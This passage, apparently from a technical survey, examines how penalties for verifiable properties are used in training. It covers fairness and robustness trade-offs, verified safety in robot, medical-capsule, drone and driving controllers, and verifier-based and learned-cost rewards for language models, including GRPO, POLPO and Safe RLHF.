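*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), revised as *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), provides the clearest evidence that making a model fairer can make it less robust. Its simplest example has two classes, which are also the protected groups, separated by a single boundary. One class is tightly clustered and the other is more spread out, so the spread-out class has more errors. Equalising the errors moves the boundary towards the tight cluster, leaving many points so close to it that a small disturbance can push them across. The most robust boundary is further from the tight cluster than the original one.

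In this example, increasing the penalty weight beyond $(K-1)/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the ratio of the two spreads, does not change the boundary any further. With $K = 3$, this threshold is 0.5.

The effect also appeared in image classifiers. On photographs of faces, fairness penalties caused up to 9 per cent more of the errors that arise only under attack. Training for both properties at once still improved robustness at every fairness weight tested, but it increased the errors on clean images. Replacing the usual loss with one that can't exceed 1 per example reduced the trade-off, because misclassified points far from the boundary no longer dominated training. At least part of the trade-off therefore came from the loss function rather than the two properties.

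*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) collects further examples of harm in both directions. The paper acknowledges beneficial interactions but concentrates on harmful ones to show the risks, so its list does not indicate which are more common.

### Telling the causes of a trade-off apart

Penalising one property can make another worse because the properties are incompatible, because the network or optimiser cannot reach a solution that satisfies both, or because the penalties are weighted wrongly.

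Showing that two properties are incompatible requires a proof, such as the arithmetic for demographic parity on MEPS. A single network that meets both properties is enough to show that they are compatible, however it was found. By this test, fairness and robustness are usually compatible, because a network that gives everyone the same score satisfies both. The conflict almost always involves accuracy as well, so a useful experiment must set a minimum accuracy for a joint solution. A verifier can confirm that a particular network is a joint solution, but failing to verify that network doesn't show whether others exist.

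If a joint solution exists, the next test is to change the network's size, the training time or the starting point while keeping the properties and penalty weights fixed. For the surgical robot, the policy trained on all the properties had an average violation rate of 39.3 per cent at 400 epochs, which would have suggested a severe conflict. Further training with the same penalties reduced the rate to 3.1 per cent. Another test is to start training from a known joint solution. If training stays there, the earlier runs had failed to find it, but if training moves away and lowers the total loss, the joint solution does not minimise that loss.

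The total loss can reveal failed optimisation too. In one of Rahman and colleagues' COMPAS runs, individual fairness had a total weight of 1 and no other measure had any. In another, its total weight was 2.7 and group parity had 0.3. The individual ratio nevertheless fell from 0.83 to 0.76, and accuracy fell as well. If $R$ is the group ratio in the run without group parity, both networks can be exact minima only if

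$$(2.7 - 1)(0.83 - 0.76) \le 0.3\,(0.89 - R),$$

which requires $R$ to be below 0.50. Even without any penalty, the corresponding ratios on COMPAS started between 0.55 and 0.64. Most likely, at least one run stopped short of its minimum, although differences between training and test data may also have contributed.

A sweep over weights can test the remaining cause, but only if the steps between weights are small enough. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tried three weights on a fairness term in models that predict students' answers. Small weights changed almost nothing. At a weight of 1, one model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones, fell from 0.839 to 0.711, yet the gain in fairness was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper calls this a cliff, but it tested no weights between 0.3 and 1. Weights in that range could matter, as they did in CertiFair's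 sweep on German Credit.

A weighted sum cannot always reach every compromise between properties, so even a fine sweep of its weights can miss one. If a method with explicit limits finds a network that the sweep missed, using the same architecture and data, the weighted sum probably caused the miss. Rivas and Frank say their experiment lacks two controls, one with a fixed fairness weight and one with a fairness limit but no training against attacks. The second would show whether robustness increases the sacrifice needed for fairness.

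### No test of all three together

No study appears to train one network with verified penalties for safety, fairness and robustness together. Francobaldi and colleagues train each network for a single property, as do Zhang and Sun. Pore and colleagues combine many safety properties but use a verifier only after training. Rivas and Frank combine fairness with robustness, using attacks instead of proofs.

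One reason may be that safety and fairness have different standard test problems, such as collision avoidance for aircraft controllers and equal treatment of applicants for loan classifiers. Credit scoring could still support a combined experiment. The stand-in for safety could be a rule that the risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Fairness could require equal scores for applicants who differ only in sex, and robustness could require stable scores under small errors in recorded income. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that regulators already impose such monotonicity rules in credit scoring, and that checking them is as hard as certifying robustness, so the same solvers apply. An experimenter could train with each penalty alone, with each pair and with all three, and repeat this for a range of weights and network sizes. Verifying every property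 on every network would show which properties improve or get worse together.

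## Case studies of controllers, robots and driving systems

A controller's output moves the machine and so changes its next sensor readings, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. Small errors in a controller can therefore grow. If each control step widens the range of states the machine could be in by 10 per cent, the range is 117 times as wide after 50 steps, but if each step narrows it by 5 per cent, less than 8 per cent of the original width remains. Tests on single images can't show whether the range will widen or narrow. Properties of controllers also tend to cover large regions, such as every reading with an obstacle close in front, which are much larger than the small boxes around images.

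The five main cases below are the closest this research has come to use on physical systems. All their measurements come from simulators, and the only hardware evidence is video of a small wheeled robot.

| System | Properties | Who or what checked them | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 3, plus some generated in training | a verifier | simulator; video of a real robot |
| Colonoscopy capsule | 4 | a verifier | simulator |
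| Gliding drone | 4, trained one at a time | random samples and attacks | simulated flight model |
| Driving | 8 traffic rules | counts on recorded frames, then test drives | recorded simulator data and simulator |
| Drones, pendulum, navigation | stable control despite sensor error | four verification tools | simulator |

### Violation shares in robot navigation

Marchesini and colleagues trained a simulated Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot, to reach targets without a map. Its network takes 11 laser distance readings and the target's distance and direction. Three hand-written properties forbid driving forward, turning left or turning right when an obstacle is close in that direction. The property for driving forward covers every input whose front reading is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the other readings and the target's position.

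Training subtracts a sampled estimate of the violation share from the reward, and sampling is accurate enough for this. On ten networks taken from different stages of training, a verifier computed an average violation share of 76.5 per cent in about 157 seconds. Sampling gave 76.2 per cent in 0.06 seconds with 10,000 samples, and 76.0 per cent with 100.

The team compared four versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One had no penalty, one had a yes-or-no penalty for collisions, one had the violation share, and one used a multiplier to enforce a limit on collisions. The first two columns of figures come from an environment that the robots had not seen in training. The last two give the violation shares that a verifier found after training, added up over the three properties. (The paper doesn't state their unit, and it prints 1.21 where the multiplier's entries add up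 to 1.17.)

| Training | Targets reached | Collision cost | Verified violations, fixed obstacles | Verified violations, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Yes-or-no penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Violation share | 7.7 | 17.9 | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| Multiplier | 2.5 | 18.2 | 1.17 | 0.37 |

With the violation share, the robot reached 20 per cent more targets than with the yes-or-no penalty, at a 30 per cent lower collision cost. With the multiplier, it kept collisions about as low but reached only a third as many targets. This may be because the team set the limit to the average collision cost of the yes-or-no version.

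The verifier's results are less favourable. With fixed obstacles, the four totals differ by less than the results for single properties varied between runs. The multiplier did better than the violation share on the rule against driving forward into an obstacle, at 0.19 against 0.23 with fixed obstacles and 0.08 against 0.22 with moving ones. No method eliminated the violations.

### Choosing among colonoscopy controllers

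If training can't reliably remove every violation, developers can train many networks and keep one that passes verification. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, tried this on a simulated camera capsule that moves at 3 millimetres per second through soft models of the colon built from CT scans. The network receives each picture as a 4-by-4 grid of brightness values and steers up, down, left or right, or keeps its heading. A bright area means the wall is close, so four properties forbid steering towards an edge of the picture where every square has a brightness of at least 0.8.

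Both training methods gave a small penalty for touching the wall. One also used a multiplier to keep wall contact below 500 steps. From 5,000 training runs with different random starts, the team kept the 300 most successful policies for each method and ran a verifier on them. The table gives the number of policies with at least one violation.

| Forbidden action | Plain training | With multiplier |
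|---|---|---|
| Steering up towards the wall | 300 | 221 |
| Steering down towards the wall | 246 | 198 |
| Steering left towards the wall | 80 | 53 |
| Steering right towards the wall | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies with no violation at all** | **0** | **3** |

All 300 plain policies broke the rule about steering up, so none of them could pass. Corsi and colleagues suggest that training rarely produced pictures with a bright upper edge. The multiplier acted on wall contact, so it affected the four properties only indirectly, but its effect on steering up is far too large to be chance. The three fully safe policies, all in the multiplier group, are weaker evidence, because three safe policies distributed at random among the 600 would all be in that group about one time in eight.

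Three of the 300 multiplier policies passed all four properties, but the separate pass rates imply that about ten would have if the results for each property were independent. Policies that satisfy one property apparently tend to violate another, as would happen if a network avoided steering up by steering down more often.

Deployment requires only one safe policy, and the verifier's proof for it covers every brightness pattern in the four regions. Testing is a poor substitute, since in one plain policy, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe action into a forbidden one. But the approach relies on thousands of training runs and on an input of only 16 numbers, a size the team chose partly to make verification feasible.

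### A drone controller trained on boxes of sensor readings

Flinkow and colleagues put the properties of a drone controller directly into the loss. The drone is a small glider modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, and should descend along a straight line. The network takes six readings (two velocities, pitch, rate of pitching and position) and sets the drone's centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193. For each property, training penalises the worst input that a search finds in a box of readings. GradNorm sets the penalty weight.

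In the table, the error is the typical distance from the desired output as a percentage of the output's range. The last two columns give the share of test points where an attack found no violation.

| Property | Error, ordinary | Error, DL2 | Withstood attack, ordinary (%) | Withstood attack, DL2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 3.0 | 5.5 | 34.4 | 98.4 |
| Near the line at a suitable angle: moderate output | 3.0 | 8.6 | 0 | 95.3 |
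| Just above the line and pitching down fast: pitch up | 3.0 | 10.2 | 0 | 95.3 |
| Near the line: output changes slowly with the readings | 3.0 | 15.4 | 0 | 71.9 |

A fuzzy logic did better on the last property, at 93.8 per cent, but raised the error to 18 per cent of the range. Every share in the results is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests the test used only 64 points.

Random sampling would have missed many of the violations. The ordinary network met the first property on 96.9 per cent of random readings but withstood attack at only 34.4 per cent of the points. The attacks may also have missed violations, as they often did for DL2 in the image experiments, and no verifier checked the results.

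It also measured error against recorded outputs rather than in flight, so it doesn't show whether a fivefold increase would make the drone leave its line. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) tried to verify the same kind of controller with Vehicle and with CORA, a tool that encloses every state a system can reach. It found that training improved performance and robustness but was "limited in scope and usefulness" because of limitations in both tools and the complexity of the drone's motion.

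### Traffic rules and scene graphs

The drone's readings have a physical meaning, so an engineer can write a property about them. But a driving network receives camera images, and nobody can describe a red light by giving a range of values for each pixel. In *T4PC*, Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues solve this with scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as which lane a car is in and which traffic light controls that lane. They wrote eight rules based on Virginia's driving code. The premise of each rule refers to the graph, and the conclusion limits the network's acceleration or steering.

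The team recorded 400,487 frames in the CARLA simulator, which also supplied error-free scene graphs. Wherever a rule applies, training adds a hinge penalty equal to the distance between the network's output and the permitted range. If the recorded driver broke a rule, training ignores that frame's label. The penalty weights start at zero and change after every pass through the data:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \rho \sum_x R_i(\theta, x).$$

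Since the penalty $R_i$ is never negative, these weights can only rise, unlike ordinary multipliers.

The first experiment used a network that predicts steering and acceleration from a single image. In each of six rounds, the team trained it on five simulated towns and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the number of violations across all 54,730 test frames.

| Rule | Ordinary training | Trained on this rule alone | Trained on six rules |
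|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for an obstacle within 10 metres | 522 | 192 | 423 |
| Stop at a red or yellow light | 4,198 | 854 | 1,118 |
| Don't stop without a reason | 2,293 | 1,511 | 1,781 |
| Accelerate at a green light if the road is clear | 588 | 190 | 471 |
| Don't steer right from the rightmost lane | 5,912 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't steer left from the leftmost lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Violations of the red-light rule fell from 7.7 per cent of all frames to 1.6 per cent when the network trained on that rule alone. Training with a single rule raised the error in steering and acceleration by only 0.27 per cent on average. Adding a rule to an already trained network sometimes raised the error more. For the green-light rule, the acceleration error rose by 15.3 per cent.

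Most rules improved less when the network trained on all six, which Toledo and colleagues attribute to competition between the rules. No scene requires both braking and accelerating, so the rules don't contradict each other. But the network has to estimate from one image whether a car ahead is 9 or 30 metres away. If it can't distinguish these distances, one rule pushes it towards braking in such scenes and another towards accelerating. The conflict therefore comes from the limits of the network's perception, and a better camera or a larger network might reduce it.

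Toledo and colleagues also stress that no rule got worse, but this is true only of the totals. With six rules, violations of the obstacle rule rose from 133 to 227 in one town and from 38 to 70 in another.

The second experiment tested whether fewer violations on recorded frames lead to better driving. The team fine-tuned two published driving systems, TCP and InterFuser, and tested them on ten simulated routes. TCP often failed to stop at stop signs. A rule requiring the car to stop before continuing depends on whether it has already stopped, but T4PC can only use rules about a single moment. The team therefore wrote two rules for cars near a stop sign: brake if moving, and accelerate if stationary with a clear road. Fewer than 1 per cent of the frames met the conditions of either rule, so the team created more such frames by changing the recorded speed.

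Stop-sign infractions fell by 38 per cent on average, and CARLA's overall driving score rose by about 5 per cent, but TCP got stuck more often after the shortest training. For InterFuser, the longest training cut red-light infractions from 0.42 to 0.19 and collisions with pedestrians from 0.28 to 0.17, but the rate of routes not finished in time rose from 0.14 to 0.23. The reported significance tests overstate the certainty of these comparisons because each test treats 25 drives as independent, although they come from only five trained networks.

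The paper presents its dual method as a way to avoid tuning the balance between the losses. However, the team used a different step size $\rho$ for each model, 0.1 for TCP and 0.001 for InterFuser, where larger values disrupted the original training.

### Penalising the size of the output set

T4PC checks each rule on recorded frames, which leaves open what the network does if its sensors are slightly wrong. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, pass the whole set of possible sensor readings through the policy network at every training step. This gives a set that contains every action the network could choose. The sets are zonotopes, shapes described by a centre and a list of directions in which they extend. In the cheaper version of the method, training maximises

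$$Q(s, c) - \frac{\eta}{\epsilon} \sum_j \ln d_j,$$

where $Q$ is a second network's estimate of the future reward in state $s$, $c$ is the action at the centre of the set, $d_j$ is the set's width in dimension $j$, $\epsilon$ is the largest sensor error and $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Narrowing the set always lowers this penalty, and a network that ignores its sensors would have a width of zero and a penalty of minus infinity. For example, suppose a controller multiplies its reading by $W$, the best value is $W = 1$, and training minimises $\frac{1}{2}(W-1)^2 + k \ln W$, where $k$ is the penalty's weight. For $k = 0.1$ there is a local minimum at $W = 0.89$, so the controller reacts a little too weakly. Once $k$ exceeds 0.25 there is no local minimum, and $W$ shrinks towards zero.

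Wendl and colleagues observed the mild form of this effect. Their simulated drone was the most robust of those compared but climbed more slowly and reached its target later. Such cautious policies can do worse than ordinary ones when there is little or no sensor error.

The benefit appears when sensor errors are larger. The team used CORA to compute a guaranteed lower limit on the total reward over a run, allowing for sensor error at every step. Their networks could be verified for errors up to nine times as large as those the other methods' networks could be verified for. The other methods included training against attacks, which helped against the attacks used in training but gave no better guarantees than ordinary training.

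A poor guarantee doesn't prove poor behaviour, because the bounds may be loose. This method also trains networks to have small sets of the kind that CORA computes. For both reasons, the team tried other tools on the navigation task, where the robot has to avoid an obstacle.

| Tool | Time for ordinary network (seconds) | Time for set-trained network (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 21 |
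| JuliaReach | could not verify | 4 |
| NNV | could not verify | 1,903 |

All four tools verified the set-trained network, so the advantage doesn't depend on one way of computing bounds. Training took less than twice as long as usual in the version that needs less computation. The networks had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. No available tool could compute a guarantee for a simulated hopping robot with more complicated motion, so the evaluation had to rely on attacks.

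### Whether fewer violations mean fewer collisions

Robot navigation allows a direct check because researchers have both verified such networks and counted their collisions. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) compares penalties based on hand-written properties with a yes-or-no collision penalty. A verifier found that the policies trained with the property-based penalties had smaller violation shares in both training environments. Summed over five properties, the shares were 1.89 versus 2.58 with fixed obstacles and 1.83 versus 2.17 with moving ones.

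In a new environment, the order reversed. The policies trained on hand-written properties had an average collision cost of 84.9, compared with 2.4 for the yes-or-no penalty, although both reached about the same number of targets. The standard deviation over ten runs was 28.6, too small for one or two bad runs to explain the average. Marchesini and colleagues had found the opposite order in their own unseen environment, with a robot that had fewer laser readings. A low violation share is evidence only about the regions the properties describe, and the robots evidently collided in situations the five properties left out.

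Marzari and colleagues propose generating all the properties from collisions, much as Marchesini and colleagues did for cases their hand-written rules missed, and merging similar ones. This gave a collision cost of 1.8 and reached slightly more targets than the yes-or-no penalty. The difference from 2.4 is small compared with the spread between runs, and the method needs collisions to learn from, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The paper also equates one reduction in the violation share with 11,740 fewer collisions, but these are sampled inputs on which the network would choose a forbidden action, not crashes.

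Hand-written properties can also contain mistakes. In the drone study, Flinkow and colleagues define "moving fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but their own list of inputs puts that velocity between 0.97 and 3.49. As written, the premise is never true, so every network would satisfy the property. But the ordinary network failed it at every test point, so the experiment must have used another definition, probably one based on the other velocity, whose range includes −0.3. The written condition for "far above the line" also compares the drone's height with the horizontal position of a recorded data point instead of the drone's own. The resulting box of inputs therefore includes positions far below the line, where pitching down is the wrong response. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that a box can't express the original condition, which links height to horizontal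 position.

None of these studies compares accidents on real machines with and without a penalty. Marchesini et al. and Marzari et al. show their policies running on a real Turtlebot3 in videos but report no measurements from it. Wendl et al. point out that even a proof about the whole control loop covers only the assumed machine model and sensor error. They cite recent methods for fitting a model so that its predicted reachable states include the measurements from the real system.

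## Penalties and verifier verdicts in language model training

Most language models have billions of parameters, far too many for current network verifiers. However, a program can often check a single output by running tests on generated code, comparing a driving plan with the traffic rules, or checking every step of a mathematical proof. The verdict covers only that output, and the same model may fail on the next request.

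### How training uses a score without a derivative

A checker's verdict on a text has no derivative, because the text is a sequence of separate symbols and the checker is an ordinary program. Training can still use the verdict because a language model chooses its response at random. For a prompt $x$, it gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If $r(y)$ is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails, the average verdict is

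$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

The verdicts are fixed numbers, but the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is the average of $r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own responses. Training can estimate it by sampling some responses, checking them, and making the ones that passed more likely. Researchers call this a policy gradient. If a parameter $z$ gives a correct answer the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $p$ is now 0.2, the slope of the average verdict in $z$ is $p(1-p) = 0.16$, although every single verdict is 0 or 1.

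A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses pass, each of those gets a weight of $+1.73$ and each of the others $-0.58$. If none passes, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

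The division also weakens severity weights, much as balancing gradients does. Suppose a safety check is worth 10 points and a formatting check 1 point. A group whose responses differ only in formatting then produces the same weights as a group whose responses differ only in safety. The factor of 10 matters only when both kinds of failure occur in one group.

### Model checking of driving plans

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used formal verification to replace human judges. Their method works as follows:

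1. The language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, writes several lists of steps for a task such as "turn right at the traffic light".
2. The same model rewrites each list in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions.
3. A program turns the list into an automaton, a diagram of states with rules for moving between them, and combines it with a hand-made automaton of the junction.
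4. A model checker, a verifier for such diagrams, tests the combination against 15 traffic rules from every possible starting state.
5. Of two plans for the same task, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred response.

Training used about 3,000 such pairs and direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no policy gradient. DPO gives each response a score,

$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big],$$

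which is positive if the model has become more likely to write $y$ than a fixed earlier copy of itself, $\pi_0$. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss for a pair is $-\log\big[e^{s(y^+)}/(e^{s(y^+)} + e^{s(y^-)})\big]$, so training raises the score of the preferred response $y^+$ relative to the other, $y^-$.

The share of rules satisfied rose from 60 per cent to over 90 per cent, and also rose on tasks left out of training. In CARLA, the plans obeyed each of the five reported rules more often than before. The checker also found a fault that a human reader could easily miss. One early plan for a right turn checked for cars from the left and then for pedestrians, so the vehicle would turn in front of any car that arrived during the second check.

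Counting rules gives each one the same weight, but some hazards appear in several rules. Turning right in front of a car from the left breaks two to four of the 15 rules, depending on the lights and signs, while turning right towards a pedestrian may break only one. The count also favours doing nothing, because a car that never moves satisfies at least 12 of the 15 rules, or 80 per cent, more than the average plan did before training.

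Automatic verdicts have since become a common training signal for reasoning and programming, in an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of combining many checks. One standardises each check's result before adding the results up, another accounts for the difficulty of each test, and a third gives larger rewards for instructions that the model rarely follows. These weights reflect how hard a check is to pass, which may have little to do with how much harm a failure would cause.

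### POLPO: comparisons that need no weights

Yamashita and colleagues' method, Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), sets no weights. Their example has three programs and three tests. The last column adds an example weighted sum.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward | Weights 1, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | fail | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
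| 2 | fail | fail | pass | 0 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 3 | pass | fail | fail | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The all-pass reward is the same for all three programs. The pass-rate reward ranks program 1 first, and GRPO would turn it into weights of $+1.41$, $-0.71$ and $-0.71$. Training would therefore make program 2 less likely, although it is the only one that passes the third test. The weighted sum in the last column ranks program 2 first.

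POLPO compares responses only by Pareto dominance. One response dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. Program 1 dominates program 3, and program 2 is comparable with neither. A dominant response ranks higher for every choice of positive weights on the checks. No other ranking holds for every choice, because if program A fails a check that program B passes, a large enough weight on that check puts B ahead.

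To turn the comparisons into a loss, POLPO takes the DPO scores $s_i$ and sets $u_i = e^{s_i}$. It then imagines drawing a ranking from best to worst, where each place goes to one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its $u_i$. Three of the six possible rankings put program 1 ahead of program 3. With $S = u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, the two that start with program 1 have a total probability of $u_1/S$, and the ranking 2, 1, 3 has probability $\frac{u_2}{S}\cdot\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_3}$. Their sum is

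$$\frac{u_1}{S}\left(1 + \frac{u_2}{u_1 + u_3}\right) = \frac{u_1}{u_1+u_3}.$$

Program 2's score cancels out, so training only raises program 1's score relative to program 3's. In general, the loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all rankings that agree with the dominance relations. In the programming experiments, computing this loss added less than 0.1 per cent to the training time.

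#### The check that the average hid

The first test used FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise. For the divisors 3 and 11, a program must output "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the number itself otherwise. A small policy filled in three branches, each with a divisor and a word. Each input from 1 to 60 served as one check. Only two of about 5.5 million possible programs were correct.

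In all five runs for each of three pairs of divisors, POLPO reached a 90 per cent probability of writing a correct program after sampling about 96,000 to 100,000 programs. GRPO with the all-pass reward never reached that probability with a budget of 512,000 programs, because it had almost no chance of sampling a correct one to learn from. With the pass-rate reward, GRPO reached it in three, three and one of the five runs for the three pairs.

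For the divisors 3 and 11, the number 33 is the only input that requires "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 programs, the policy trained on the pass rate satisfied 98.07 per cent of the checks on average but had only a 0.03 per cent chance of answering correctly for 33. Under POLPO, that chance was 99.28 per cent. A program that fails only on 33 passes 59 of the 60 checks, or 98.3 per cent, so the failure barely lowers the average. Rewarding the pass rate also discourages some steps towards the solution. A program that handles 33 and the multiples of 11 but gets the other multiples of 3 wrong passes 41 checks, so the pass rate ranks it far below the program that passes 59, whereas POLPO ranks neither above the other.

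#### Results on language models

Yamashita and colleagues then trained language models to write code and to follow several instructions at once. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which a response passed every check. "DPO on pairs" applies the ordinary DPO loss to each dominance relation separately.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, all-pass | GRPO, pass rate | DPO on pairs | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
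| Short Python problems, 0.6 billion parameters | 30.0 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| Short Python problems, 4 billion parameters | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| Introductory competition problems | 20.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval with extra tests | 65.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| Up to five instructions (IFM5) | 27.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics with instructions, reasoning enabled | 6.2 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 33.8 |

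POLPO scores best in every row, but by much smaller margins than in FizzBuzz. The third and fourth rows come from single training runs, and the lead on HumanEval is only three problems out of 164. On IFM5, DPO on pairs does almost as well, which suggests most of the gain there comes from using dominance rather than POLPO's joint loss. The joint loss seems to matter more on the Python problems.

All these checks are tests and format rules, so a program that passes its three tests may still fail on other inputs. POLPO gets no training signal from a group in which no response dominates another. If two responses each have an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each check, one dominates the other 59 per cent of the time with three checks but only 0.6 per cent with 20. Real checks overlap, which makes dominance more common, but a long list of unrelated requirements could still leave little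 training signal. Pareto dominance also does not rank a safe but badly formatted answer against an unsafe but well formatted one. The loss accepts any consistent partial order, so developers could add a rule that ranks the safe answer higher.

### Harm costs learned from people

No program can decide whether an answer about medicines or weapons is harmful, so developers train a second model to predict people's judgements and use its output as a cost. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm, then to rank answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that unsafe answers should get a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

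The original aim was a cost of at most zero for every answer. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ is a safety margin. A multiplier enforces the limit by dual ascent. Since costs can be negative, very safe answers can make up for harmful ones. If 90 answers cost $-1$ each and 10 cost $+5$ each, the average is $-0.4$, which meets the limit with $d = 0$ although a tenth of the answers are harmful.

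After three rounds of training with this method, the share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. In the first round, the team compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost. The model favoured helpfulness too strongly at weights of 0.01 and 0.5, and harmlessness too strongly at 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced answers, but GPT-4, acting as the judge, still rated the answers from the model trained with the multiplier as better. The team tested no weights between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist.

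A cost below zero predicts that crowdworkers would judge an answer harmless, but doesn't prove that it is. Over the three rounds, the cost models classified 84.5 to 95.6 per cent of answers correctly, and the workers agreed on safety only 66.5 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also lacks a formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 paper's method replaces that limit with a requirement that must hold with high confidence. This requirement still applies to the learned cost, so it can't correct the cost model's mistakes.

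#### A barrier instead of a learned multiplier

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *L3Ms*, report that the multiplier in this kind of training is extremely sensitive to its step size. This contrasts with the small classification problem of Ramirez and colleagues, where most step sizes worked. Their alternative adds a logarithmic barrier, a term that rises steeply as a quantity approaches its limit. With $k$ limits, it acts like a multiplier of

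$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{\mu}{k\,\max(m_i,\ \mu^2)},$$

where $m_i$ is the remaining margin, which is negative if the model exceeds the limit. Training gradually reduces $\mu$. With two limits and $\mu = 0.1$, the effective weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at a margin of 0.05, and 5 once the limit is exceeded. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, it depends on the current margin rather than on accumulated past violations.

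The team first limited the average length of answers. With a range of 50 to 75 tokens (words or parts of words), the average was 64.4, and the averages for nine other ranges also fell within their limits. Individual answers could still fall outside the range because the limits applied only to averages. For helpfulness and harmlessness, both the barrier and the ordinary multipliers met the limits, but the multipliers overshot them and fitted the task data slightly less well. The prediction losses differed by at most 0.008, on values of about 0.82, so the barrier's main advantage may be that it is easier to tune.

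#### A fixed hinge penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the multiplier and subtract a hinge penalty with a fixed weight $w$. The objective becomes $\mathbb{E}[R] - w\max(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C] - e)$, where $e$ is the limit on expected cost. The cost $C$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe.

Under the theorem, the best model exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the weight $w \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The proof assumes that the constrained solution's average reward is not negative. Without that assumption, the same argument requires twice the weight. In either version, "certifiable" refers to the classifier's average score. With a limit of 0.5, the classifier could rate half of the answers certainly unsafe and the other half certainly safe, and the model would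 receive no penalty.

The team chose the weight by trial instead of using the formula. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) still exceeded the classifier's threshold. With a fixed weight of 30, every answer was below the threshold, but helpfulness dropped considerably. An exact hinge penalty with a high enough weight should not make the ideal solution less helpful, so the drop probably arose in training.

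A further experiment separated the penalty from the cost model. Human evaluators judged the answers, and the table gives percentages.

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| Safe RLHF | fixed hinge | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| Pandit and colleagues | multiplier | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| Pandit and colleagues | fixed hinge | 93.6 | 90.3 |

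Changing the cost model helped more than changing the penalty, and changing both helped most. However, the prompts came from the collection that Pandit and colleagues had built to train and test their own cost model. They also report that Safe RLHF's cost model labelled 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe. That implies an overall accuracy of 58 per cent on their test set, far below the figures Dai and colleagues give, so the two teams may have applied the model differently.

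### How severity enters the cost

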